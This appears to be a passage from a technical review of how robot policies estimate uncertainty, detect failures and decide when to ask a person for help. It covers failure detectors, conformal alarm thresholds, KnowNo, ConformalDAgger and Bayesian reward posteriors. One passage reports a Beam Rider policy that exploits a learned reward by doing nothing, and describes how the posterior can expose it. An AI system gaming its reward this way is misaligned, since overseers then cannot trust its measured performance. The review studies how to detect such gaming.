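Keller and colleagues altered the instructions, images and robot state to create larger differences within each task. They used new policies trained on all ten tasks and a stronger policy that had also been trained on the same kinds of change. The AUROC in the table measures how well the action-expert head distinguished altered starts from ordinary ones.

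| Change | AUROC of the head | Policy's success (%) | Stronger policy's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79 | 79 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 0 | 50 |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 1.00 | 13 | 58 |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 0.99 | 27 | 68 |

For these changes, unfamiliarity was a good reason to ask for help. Across all the changes in this test, the head's AUROC for predicting failure within a task rose to 0.79, compared with 0.75 for VFD. For choosing which starts to hand over, the head scored 0.46 and VFD 0.40 on the handover scale. The scores can therefore rank situations within a task if they differ in ways that affect the policy.

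However, how easily a change was detected did not reliably indicate how much it would reduce success. Among changes that the head detected almost perfectly, the loss of success ranged from less than 20 percentage points to complete failure. Some changes to the scene were only moderately detectable but reduced success by about 40 points. Mild image noise made the wrist-camera features look unfamiliar without any observed loss of success. The rank correlation between detectability and lost success was 0.75 to 0.79 for the two heads and VFD, but these values depend on which changes were included.

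The kernel formula can distinguish the harmless broom from the obstacle in the arm's path only if the policy's features already give more weight to what matters for the task.

Even a harmful change isn't always a reason to ask for help. Moving the workspace camera hurt the original policy and the stronger one by similar amounts, so handing over control gained little. When an obstruction partly hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 points worse than the original. The stronger policy stood in for a human helper and started each task from the beginning, so these results don't establish how much a person could help or whether a person could take over halfway through.

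### Learning from failed runs

A more direct approach is to train a failure detector on runs with known outcomes. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAFE*, using the last-layer features of several VLAs. They had noticed in a two-dimensional plot that the features of failed runs from different tasks gathered in the same region, so a detector might learn signs of failure that also apply to tasks outside its training data.

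In the simpler of their two detectors, a small network g reads the embedding e at each timestep. A function σ limits each output to between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Training pushes this sum up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The second detector uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier timesteps. Both detectors need only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. For the physical tests, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, 780 in total.

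The table gives the average AUROC in percent over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark. Here the distance methods also used failed runs, comparing an embedding's distance from past successes with its distance from past failures.

| Detector | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 81.3 | 73.9 |
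| SAFE, running sum | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 |

SAFE's learned detector was hardly better than measuring distances to labelled examples on familiar tasks, but it beat this nearest-neighbour method by three to four points on new ones. With π0, another flow-matching VLA, variation in sampled gripper commands predicted failures on new tasks slightly better than SAFE did.

SAFE labels the whole of a failed run as a failure, including the part before anything went wrong. If a robot drops a pot halfway through, the detector can tell the run from successful ones by recognising the dropped pot, which is too late to prevent the accident. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure began (*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, 2026).

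This requires more detailed labels, so they used the AI model Gemini to mark the time and type of each failure in a collection of 3,180 runs, at about one cent per failed run. They measured how often each detector raised an alarm before the failure, at false-alarm rates of up to 40%. A detector that caught failures early only as often as it raised false alarms would score 20%. LIBERO-X is a larger simulated benchmark, and its "new skills" are kinds of manipulation absent from the detector's training data.

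| Detector | LIBERO-10, seen tasks (%) | LIBERO-10, new tasks (%) | LIBERO-X, seen tasks (%) | LIBERO-X, new skills (%) | Physical robot, seen tasks (%) | Physical robot, new task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 75.1 | 47.9 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 75.5 | 34.9 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.7 | 40.2 | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |

The distance method was best on the seen tasks in both simulations but fell below 20% on new skills. VLA-TuG kept more of its accuracy, which supports training on the period before a failure. But its early warnings on a new physical task were only slightly better than the 20% reference. The LIBERO-10 results in the table are for π0.5; with GR00T, another VLA, SAFE did better than VLA-TuG on new tasks. Gemini labelled the failure times, so its mistakes could affect both the training and the test.

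Podolinsky and colleagues set alarm thresholds to limit both false alarms and missed or late detections. VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten types of failure is about to occur, such as a failed grasp. This could help a robot choose between stopping, retrying and calling a person. On a new physical task, though, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always predicting the most common type.

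New lighting or wording can also make a failure detector unreliable, even if the task stays the same. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, addressed this by rerunning the policy with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions. They used these runs both to train a SAFE detector and to set its alarm threshold. For π0 on a physical robot, they trained the detector on 76 runs (44 ordinary and 32 altered), of which 53 failed, and used another 72 runs to set the threshold.

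The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. Each score for the two detectors is an average over nine alarm settings. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs action tokens.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
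| π0, physical robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, physical robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting, but for π0 on the physical robot it scored well below a rule that always predicts failure (last column). That rule gets a high F1 score when more than half the runs fail, but it would be useless in practice because it would stop every run. The detectors' scores are also averaged over alarm settings, including some that an engineer might never choose. The results are therefore good evidence that varied training conditions help, but weaker evidence that the detector is ready to use.

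Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a detector in simulation and used physical runs only to set its threshold. It did better than one trained only on the small physical dataset, so simulated failures can replace some of the costly physical ones.

### What each approach misses

An unfamiliarity score can miss a failure in a scene that the demonstrations cover well, because the policy may have learned the task poorly or an object may slip in one run and not in the next. Seligmann and colleagues write that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both the features and the actions look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. A detector trained on failed runs can catch some of these. In one of Gu and colleagues' physical tests, SAFE raised an alarm after the policy froze.

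A failure detector can miss a kind of failure that was absent from its training runs. If every recorded failure was a missed grasp, the detector has no examples of collisions to learn from. An unfamiliarity score might still respond to the scene that leads to a collision, because it requires only examples of normal scenes. However, both methods can fail because of feature collapse. If an obstacle leaves the features unchanged, neither a distance nor a classifier based only on those features can respond to it.

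A kernel head is also easier to update than a failure detector. After retraining a policy, an engineer can refit the kernel head from the demonstrations alone. Retraining the detector requires runs of the new policy, since the old one's mistakes may no longer occur. VLA-TuG itself trains in about seven seconds, so most of the effort goes into collecting and labelling those runs.

The kernel head has an advantage for choosing demonstrations because its score falls wherever someone adds one. A failure detector's score can stay high if the robot keeps dropping a bowl because its gripper is worn, and more demonstrations of the same grasp may not help. The failure detector is better for stopping a robot before it drops the bowl, provided its training runs included similar drops.

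## What can conformal prediction guarantee without a posterior?

Conformal prediction can bound how often a robot's prediction sets miss the right answer, or how often a monitor raises a false alarm, whatever policy the robot runs. But the guarantee holds on average over many situations, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the robot is in a particular scene. Its usual form also no longer holds when the scene differs from the ones used for calibration.

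### Nine recorded errors

Suppose a policy predicts where an expert would move the gripper next. An engineer records nine situations not used in training and measures how far each prediction is from the expert's choice. The errors, from smallest to largest, are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0, 2.6, 3.1, 4.2 and 7.5 cm.

Split conformal prediction turns these errors into prediction sets. With N calibration errors and an allowed miss rate α, the engineer picks the error with rank

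k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.2, k is 8 and the error is 4.2 cm. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every position within 4.2 cm of the policy's prediction, and it includes the expert's choice with a probability of at least 80%. For α = 0.1, the radius grows to 7.5 cm. For α = 0.05, k is 10, but there is no tenth error, so the set has to include every position. A useful set at that level needs at least 19 recorded situations.

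This works because the new situation's error can be ranked alongside the other nine. If every order of the ten errors is equally likely, the new one has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. This condition is called exchangeability, and independent situations drawn from one unchanging source satisfy it. The argument needs no prior, likelihood or access to the weights, and it holds even for a poor policy, though the sets are larger.

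Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average across situations, not in each one. Suppose nine in ten tables are clear and one in ten is cluttered. A method that always covers the expert's choice on clear tables and never on cluttered ones meets a 90% coverage target, even though it fails where the robot needs help. A Bayesian posterior does provide an uncertainty estimate for the cluttered table, but the quality of that estimate depends on the prior and the likelihood.

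### Alarm thresholds from successful runs

The same calculation can set the threshold for any of the failure scores described earlier, such as disagreement between policies or distance from the demonstrations. The engineer records some successful runs and uses the highest score from each in place of the nine errors. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its score stays below the threshold for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

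*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task and α = 0.05, so the threshold was the highest score in any of the 19. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the researchers might have recorded. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate has a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) of being above 10%.

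Small departures from the formula matter with so few runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction from N to N + 1, so it describes its error level as approximate. With 20 runs and α = 0.1, the correction moves the threshold from the 18th score to the 19th, which lowers the expected false-alarm rate from 14.3% to 9.5%.

A single threshold can also be too high for much of a run. Suppose a score is normally about 8 while the robot grasps an object and about 2 while the robot carries it. A threshold of 9 would miss a reading of 5 during carrying, even though that is unusual. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* calls the constant threshold conservative and also tests one that varies over time. The method averages the score at each timestep over one part of the calibration runs, then finds the largest deviation from that average in each run of another part. A quantile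 of these deviations sets the width of a band around the average. *SAFE* uses such a band for its learned detector, and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses one to stop a VLA early when its predicted chance of success is low.

These guarantees cover false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that outputs random numbers can have a false-alarm rate of 5% and still miss nearly every failure. Alarm times can also be misleading. Römer and colleagues point out that a monitor is useless if it raises an alarm at the start of every run, even though it detects failures very early.

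Their experiments also illustrate what happens without exchangeability. They set each monitor's threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the calibration runs, so about 10% of successful runs should have triggered an alarm. With unfamiliar objects behind the physical robot, velocity-field disagreement stayed close to that rate, but logpZO and random network distillation raised alarms in more than half of the successful runs.

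*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear and changes in the environment, operator behaviour or sensors have this effect, and that long deployments may need new thresholds. Rajaprakash and colleagues also calibrate on altered runs, but this restores the guarantee only if the robot later meets the same mixture of ordinary and altered conditions. Engineers can rarely know that mixture in advance.

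### Asking when several options remain

A monitor's false-alarm rate is how often it interrupts successful runs. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to control how often a robot chooses the wrong plan. Its method, KnowNo, is for robots in which a large language model picks the next step and a separate controller carries it out.

The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. For calibration, the researchers labelled the correct option in 400 scenarios and recorded one minus the probability the model gave it. If q is the conformal quantile of these scores, the prediction set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. The robot acts if the set contains exactly one option. Otherwise it asks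 the person to choose.

For example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. Suppose q = 0.8, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.45 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot asks which one. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot takes the plastic bowl without asking.

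Ren and colleagues wanted to use one calibration set for all later deployments, so they corrected for the chance that its scenarios were unrepresentative. With 400 calibration scenarios, they have to set the target success rate at about 89% to be 99% sure that the robot will succeed at least 85% of the time. Labelling the scenarios took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

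In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot observes next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Whole tasks can still be exchangeable, so KnowNo treats each one as a single calibration example. It scores the task by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step.

The table gives the results with physical robots. "Simple set" adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a chosen level. The researchers tuned that level so that both methods would choose correct plans equally often.

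| Task and method | Target (%) | Correct plans (%) | Completed tasks (%) | Steps with a request for help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75 | 76 | 74 | 58 |
| Sorting food, simple set | – | 76 | 72 | 72 |
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 85 | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Office kitchen, simple set | – | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Office kitchen, no help | – | 62 | 51 | 0 |

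KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both settings and needed less help than the simple set, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting runs. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks, below the 85% target, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, that the controller can execute the plan and that the person answers faithfully.

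The guarantee doesn't depend on a good language model. When the researchers replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, 87% of plans were still correct, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to teams of robots. Each robot builds its own prediction set and asks other robots or a person for help if more than one option remains.

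KnowNo suits a robot that must choose between two holes for a block, because a person can tell it which hole is right. It can't detect that the arm is unable to insert the block in either hole. An end-to-end policy raises two more problems. It outputs continuous movements instead of a short list of plans, and its errors change what the robot sees next.

### Adjusting the interval while the robot runs

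Quantile tracking avoids exchangeability by changing the size of the prediction set after every answer. Suppose the set contains all actions within a distance q of the policy's prediction. After each timestep, the program learns the true answer and updates

q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(err_t − α)

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. A miss widens the set by γ(1 − α), and a hit narrows it by γα. With α = 0.1, one miss cancels nine hits, so q can only settle if about one answer in ten falls outside.

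The proof takes two lines. Adding up the updates over T timesteps gives

q_{T+1} − q₁ = γ(number of misses − αT)

If no error can exceed B, the left side is at most B + γ in size, because the set can't miss once q is larger than B and can't hit once q is below zero. Dividing by γT gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + γ)/(γT)

The inequality holds for any sequence of situations, even if the expert changes their mind halfway through. However, it limits only the average miss rate over a long period, so the set can still miss many times in a row.

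The update also needs the true answer at every timestep, and an expert who supplied it every time might as well control the robot. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* therefore introduced intermittent quantile tracking, which updates only when feedback arrives:

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ/p_t)(err_t − α)·obs_t

Here obs_t is 1 if the expert gives an action and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the probability that they give one. Dividing by p_t makes up for the missing updates. If feedback arrives a fifth of the time, each update is five times as large, so the average change per timestep stays the same.

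If α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, then γ/p = 0.05. A miss widens the set by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 m (4.5 cm), and a hit narrows it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 m (0.5 cm). Without feedback, the set stays the same size.

With a constant step, the limit on the gap between the average miss rate and α becomes

(B + γ/p)/(γT)

If no error can exceed 30 cm, the miss rate after T timesteps can exceed its target by at most 35/T. After 100 timesteps, it could still be 35 percentage points above the target, and bringing the limit down to one point takes 3,500 timesteps. A larger step size lowers the limit sooner but makes the sets erratic. With γ = 0.1, the limit falls to 8/T, but a single miss widens the set by 45 cm, more than the largest possible error.

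This limit also holds only on average over the times when feedback arrives. If none arrives, the set never changes and can miss every time. The proof assumes that, given what the robot observes, feedback is no more likely after a miss than after a hit. Real people would probably step in more often when the robot is wrong. If they corrected only misses, every correction would widen the set, and the robot would ask for help more often than it needed to.

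### ConformalDAgger

ConformalDAgger uses these intervals to decide when a robot should ask for the expert's action. Intermittent quantile tracking puts an interval around each component of the policy's predicted action, and the robot asks when the intervals' combined width exceeds a threshold.

In the main simulation, a robot had to carry a cup to the place an expert wanted. The researchers trained the robot on ten demonstrations, then ran 15 rounds and retrained it after each one. Each round had two attempts of at most 100 timesteps. The expert volunteered an action 20% of the time, whether or not the robot asked. In one condition, the expert chose a new goal from the fifth round.

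When the expert's behaviour changed, the share of timesteps with expert feedback rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger. It stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which relies partly on disagreement between policies. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. With the extra feedback, the retrained ConformalDAgger policy matched the expert's new behaviour more closely. LazyDAgger, which hands over control when a classifier predicts that the robot will differ from the expert, needed more interventions.

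The comparison of miss rates is less fair than the comparison of interventions. EnsembleDAgger doesn't produce prediction intervals, so the researchers used three standard deviations of its policies' predictions, and that range doesn't adjust to the errors. ConformalDAgger's final miss rate of 0.2 was twice the 0.1 the researchers aimed for in their other tests. Short attempts are one likely reason. Another may be that the method moves the lower and upper ends of each interval separately, so if each end can miss 10% of the time, the whole interval can miss 20%.

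When the expert's goal stayed the same, all the methods asked for little help. When the researchers moved the robot's starting position instead of the goal, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well, and only marginally better than the other two.

These results also depend on the threshold. At half the chosen threshold, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger asked for help 70–80% of the time in the first round, before anything had changed. At one and a half times the chosen threshold, EnsembleDAgger did not detect the new goal, while ConformalDAgger still adapted. At three times the chosen threshold, ConformalDAgger might never ask for help and would depend on actions the expert volunteered. Conformal prediction calibrates the interval, but the engineer still has to choose how wide it can get before the robot asks for help.

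The whiteboard task tested ConformalDAgger on a physical arm with seven joints. The arm's diffusion policy, which turns noise into actions much as a flow-matching policy does, received camera images and predicted 16 future actions at once. The researchers trained it on 50 straight-line demonstrations, ran it 25 times with an expert available, and then retrained it. When the expert switched to a zig-zag, ConformalDAgger requested more help than EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger (a simpler relative of LazyDAgger), and its retrained robot drew a more distinct zig-zag.

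This is weak evidence against ensembles, because the physical "ensemble" was one diffusion policy sampled three times, which can't measure epistemic uncertainty. But a real ensemble might not have done better, since several policies trained only on straight lines would probably all have produced a straight line too.

### What the interval can't show

The size of the interval depends on past errors, not on what the robot sees now. If a trolley appears in the robot's path, the interval stays the same width until someone provides a correction. Suppose q starts at 1 cm and the robot asks when q exceeds 7 cm. With the numbers used above, one miss raises q to 5.5 cm and a second raises it to 10 cm. If feedback arrives on a fifth of timesteps, the robot takes ten timesteps on average before it asks, which may be too late to avoid the trolley.

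In practice, the researchers used large steps, so the intervals adjust faster. On the physical robot, γ was 0.15 times the largest recent error. While the robot isn't asking and p is 0.2, one miss then widens an interval's limit by about two thirds of that error. This faster adjustment has little to do with the long-run guarantee. ConformalDAgger also resets the interval at the start of each episode, so the guarantee restarts too. The researchers acknowledge that robots run for limited periods and that the gap may be large when runs are short and feedback is rare.

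So quantile tracking and the unfamiliarity scores from the last section detect different changes. The distance from the demonstrations can rise as soon as the trolley comes into view, but it can't detect that an expert now prefers zig-zags on a familiar board. Quantile tracking can detect that new preference after the expert has acted on it. A robot that may face both kinds of change could use both methods.

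Covering the expert's action is also different from succeeding at the task. An interval 60 cm wide may contain the expert's action and hundreds of harmful ones. If the robot steers left around a post where the expert would have steered right, the update records a large error even though both routes are safe. After enough such errors, the robot will ask for help with a task it can already do.

### Intervals that depend on the observation

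An interval can adapt to the current scene if the policy learns to predict its own likely error. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a robot arm that a person controls with a joystick. The joystick moves in two directions but the arm has seven joints, so a neural network has to infer the joint movements the person intends.

The researchers trained the network to output a best guess â and estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles for each joint. They then multiplied the distances to the two percentiles, Δ⁻ and Δ⁺, by a factor λ:

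[â − λ_t Δ⁻(x), â + λ_t Δ⁺(x)]

The distances depend on the current input x, while λ_t depends on how well the earlier intervals performed. If the person's movements are easier to predict near a cup than in open space, the interval can narrow as the arm approaches the cup.

To set λ_t, the program takes a quantile of past errors at a level 1 − α_t, and updates the level by

α_{t+1} = α_t + 0.005(α − err_t)

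The table gives the coverage for a target of 90%. For the second and third rows, one of the researchers moved the arm directly or by long detours.

| Test | Before calibration (%) | After calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cup by the handle or the lip | 52.7 | 92.6 |
| Reaching a goal directly | 82.1 | 91.9 |
| Reaching a goal by long detours | 68.8 | 90.2 |

Calibration corrected the network's overconfidence. An ensemble of five networks was underconfident. On a cup task with one preferred grasp, its intervals covered every action but were about 17 times as wide as those of the conformal method, which covered 94%.

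With people who used the joystick in unfamiliar ways, coverage before calibration was below 10%. Calibration raised it towards the 90% target, but coverage still fell short on the short recordings. This is consistent with the theory, which limits the gap between actual and target coverage to 181/T over T timesteps when α starts at 0.1, and so guarantees nothing until the recording has more than 200 timesteps. Each miss also lowers α_t by 0.0045, so after 23 misses in a row α_t is below zero and the interval has to include every action. Quantile tracking, which the later paper adopted, keeps the intervals finite.

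Zhao and colleagues report that their method detects uncertainty but can't determine whether it comes from people's different preferences or from imprecise demonstrations. The percentiles come from one network trained on past recordings, so the range between them, like any single policy's spread, may be too narrow in a scene unlike those recordings. λ can correct this, but only after some misses. The tests also replayed recorded movements, so the program always received the person's intended movement. During real use, the robot receives only the joystick input, and someone would have to supply the intended movements.

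### Switching to a safer policy

The missing answers are less of a problem if the robot predicts something it will soon observe. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a simulated car predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be in three timesteps. After those timesteps pass, the program measures the true distance and updates the quantile without human feedback.

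The car has a fast policy and a cautious one. It converts the predicted distance into a danger score between 0 and 1, adds the tracked quantile as a safety margin, and switches to the cautious policy when the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained the policies and the predictor at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, then let the car drive faster. The table gives the average time until the car collided or the run ended at 40 seconds.

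| Policy | 20–30 m/s (s) | 20–40 m/s (s) | 20–50 m/s (s) | Average speed in the last test (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained with the prediction as an input | 32.7 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 34.1 |
| Trained with the prediction and the quantile | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 | 34.0 |
| Switching | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 | 25.3 |

The switching car was much safer partly because it drove more slowly. But when Huang and colleagues varied the threshold to compare methods at similar levels of safety, the conformal version drove faster than versions based on dropout, an ensemble or the prediction alone.

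Giving the quantile to a neural network that learned how to use it through reinforcement learning worked less well. Huang and colleagues suggest that the quantile was always small during training, so the network never learned how to respond to a large one. The same problem could affect any end-to-end policy that receives its own uncertainty as an input, since it may encounter high values only after deployment.

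Another test of switching used a four-legged robot that predicted when its camera system would lose track of its position. The robot slowed down when the predicted risk plus the quantile was high. On most routes, it followed its planned path more accurately than a version without the quantile, though it usually took longer. Each figure comes from only three runs.

The safety argument for switching assumes that if the quantile stays high for long enough, the robot's behaviour brings the miss rate below α. The researchers call this assumption "eventually safe". A car can satisfy it by slowing down, because nearby vehicles become easier to predict. A robot arm holding a full pan over a stove may have no equally safe fallback. Even when the assumption holds, the result limits errors in the predicted distance, not the number of collisions.

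### Setting the threshold by success

Conformal alarm thresholds control false alarms, and conformal intervals control how often the expert's action falls outside them. Engineers would often rather control sensitivity, the share of failures that the robot catches. *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the threshold for asking to track sensitivity. An engineer can instead choose to track the share of valid plans that the robot carries out without asking, or the overall success rate.

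When the robot is uncertain, it shows the person its planned action, such as where it will grasp and insert a bolt. The person approves or rejects the plan, so each request gives the program a direct judgement of whether the robot was about to fail. An approved plan also becomes a new demonstration, so the person doesn't have to give one.

The program fits a curve for the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty. It uses that curve to guess the outcomes of the actions it didn't ask about, then picks the threshold that would have caught the desired share of failures. It also asks at random now and then, because otherwise it would never learn how often the robot fails when its uncertainty is low. If the threshold catches a share s of failures and the robot makes a random request with probability r, the total share is

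s + r(1 − s)

In the robot experiments, the target was 0.9 and r was 0.2, so the threshold itself had to catch 87.5% of failures.

Luijkx and colleagues tested nine targets for each of the three measures on handwritten digits, and the threshold kept each measure close to its target. It also kept sensitivity near 0.9 in four simulated pick-and-place tasks and when a physical arm assembled a model engine. This is experimental evidence, not a guarantee like conformal prediction's, because the method depends on the fitted curve. The method also can't make a poor uncertainty score useful. If the score were unrelated to failure, the robot would have to ask about 90% of its actions to catch 90% of its failures.

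The method suits robots that choose among ready-made skills, such as picking and placing, and Luijkx and colleagues don't propose it for end-to-end policies. A person can judge a grasp point on a picture in a few seconds. Approving one of SmolVLA's chunks of 50 actions before the robot moves would be much harder, and the next chunk would soon need approval too.

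## Can a small posterior be kept alongside a large policy?

An engineer can leave a large network unchanged and keep a posterior over something small beside it, such as the last layer of a reward model, the task a person has in mind or the goal they are reaching for. This posterior takes little compute, and its entropy has a clear meaning. But it covers only the unknowns the engineer chose, so it can be narrow while the large network is wrong. The kernel-variance head applied this idea to unfamiliar scenes, and most other versions apply it to what a person wants.

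### Sampling only the last layer

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had to solve a planning problem for every proposed reward, and it usually relied on hand-built features. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed both requirements with a method called Bayesian REX. They first trained a network to compress each image from an Atari game into 64 numbers. It learned to rank demonstrations and to do several tasks that need no reward labels, such as inferring which action led from one image to the next. They then froze the network and made the reward a weighted sum of its outputs:

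R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) contains the 64 numbers for image s, and only the weights w have a posterior. The reward for a whole demonstration is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of φ(s) over its images. The program computes and stores Φ once per demonstration. With 12 demonstrations, scoring a proposed w then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, without rerunning the network or the game. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes, whereas the older method needed more than ten hours on a graphics card to draw one.

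To test the result, Brown and colleagues trained a game-playing policy on the posterior's mean reward, without using the game score. T-REX, an earlier method, finds a single best-fitting reward from the same ranked demonstrations. The table gives average game scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
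| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

The learned policies beat the best demonstration in every game. In Enduro, a policy trained on the single most probable reward scored only 135, so averaging over the posterior helped considerably there.

The posterior can also expose a policy that exploits a flaw in the learned reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the game timed out, with a real score of zero. Its predicted reward still averaged 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies. But the 5th percentile of its predicted reward over the sampled reward functions was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that ordinary policy.

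The same check failed in Breakout. The do-nothing policy had a 5th percentile of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of the weakest ordinary policy, which did score some points. A policy with a real score of 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, probably because the demonstrations never scored above 32 and so contained little evidence about such good play. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked game from the do-nothing policy and one from the high-scoring policy, their 5th percentiles changed to −13.5 and 289. A policy that behaves well can therefore have a low percentile because the robot needs another comparison.

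### What the frozen features hide

If Σ is the posterior covariance of w, the variance of the difference in reward between behaviours A and B is

(Φ_A − Φ_B)ᵀ Σ (Φ_A − Φ_B)

Suppose A is quieter than B, but the network's features don't capture loudness and are otherwise the same for both. Then Φ_A − Φ_B is zero, so the predicted difference in reward has zero variance, however wide the posterior over w. Under the posterior, A and B are certain to be equally good, and asking the person to compare them can't change that. Brown and colleagues trained the features on several tasks partly because features trained only on a few rankings might miss something that matters to the true reward.

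An engineer could instead let the whole reward network vary by training an ensemble. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried this with reward models that predict which of two text summaries people prefer. Every member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters in the main experiments. Each copy had its own randomly initialized final layer, and training updated all its layers using its own random selection of the training comparisons.

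Gleave and Irving had the ensemble choose 4,096 comparisons for people to label, each time picking the one of 16 random candidates on which its members disagreed most. This worked no better than choosing at random. To see why, they replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probability of each answer. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't imply a useful estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

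Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, but they didn't test this by pretraining several. They also acknowledge that random selection may be hard to beat on such a narrow task. Later results for velocity-field disagreement suggest that disagreement can still be useful when models share a starting point, since two copies of SmolVLA ranked LIBERO tasks fairly well. However, some of those tasks had no demonstrations, which probably made them easier to tell apart than two pairs of summaries.

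*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a design that needs less compute. It freezes the language model and trains several small reward networks on its final embedding. The mean of their outputs is the estimated reward r, and the standard deviation σ gives the range r ± βσ, where β is a constant. The small networks can start from entirely different weights, so their outputs may differ more than those of fine-tuned copies. But they all receive the same embedding, so feature collapse affects them all.

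### A posterior over known tasks

A robot can also keep a posterior over tasks it has already learned. In Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh's *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the robot first learns Q(s, a; ω), the future reward from taking action a in state s if the task is ω. For a simulated car, ω describes preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. During a drive, ω is unknown, but the car can ask the person to choose between two actions. It then uses the answer to update its posterior over ω with Bayes' rule.

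The car picks its questions by their expected value of information (EVOI), which is the expected improvement in its next decision. If q is the answer,

EVOI = E_q[max_a E(Q | q)] − max_a E(Q)

Suppose two preferences are equally likely, and each favours a different route. If the right route is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, a reliable answer raises the expected value from 5 to 10, so the expected value of information (EVOI) is 5. If the wrong route is worth 9.8, the EVOI is only 0.1. The information gain is one bit in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how much worse the wrong route is. The car asks the best available question if its EVOI exceeds a threshold.

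Myers and colleagues compared this rule with two others in a study with 22 people. One of the other rules triggered a question about the two best actions whenever the estimated value of the best action was uncertain, and the other triggered questions at random times.

| Average result | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Immediate repeats of a question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
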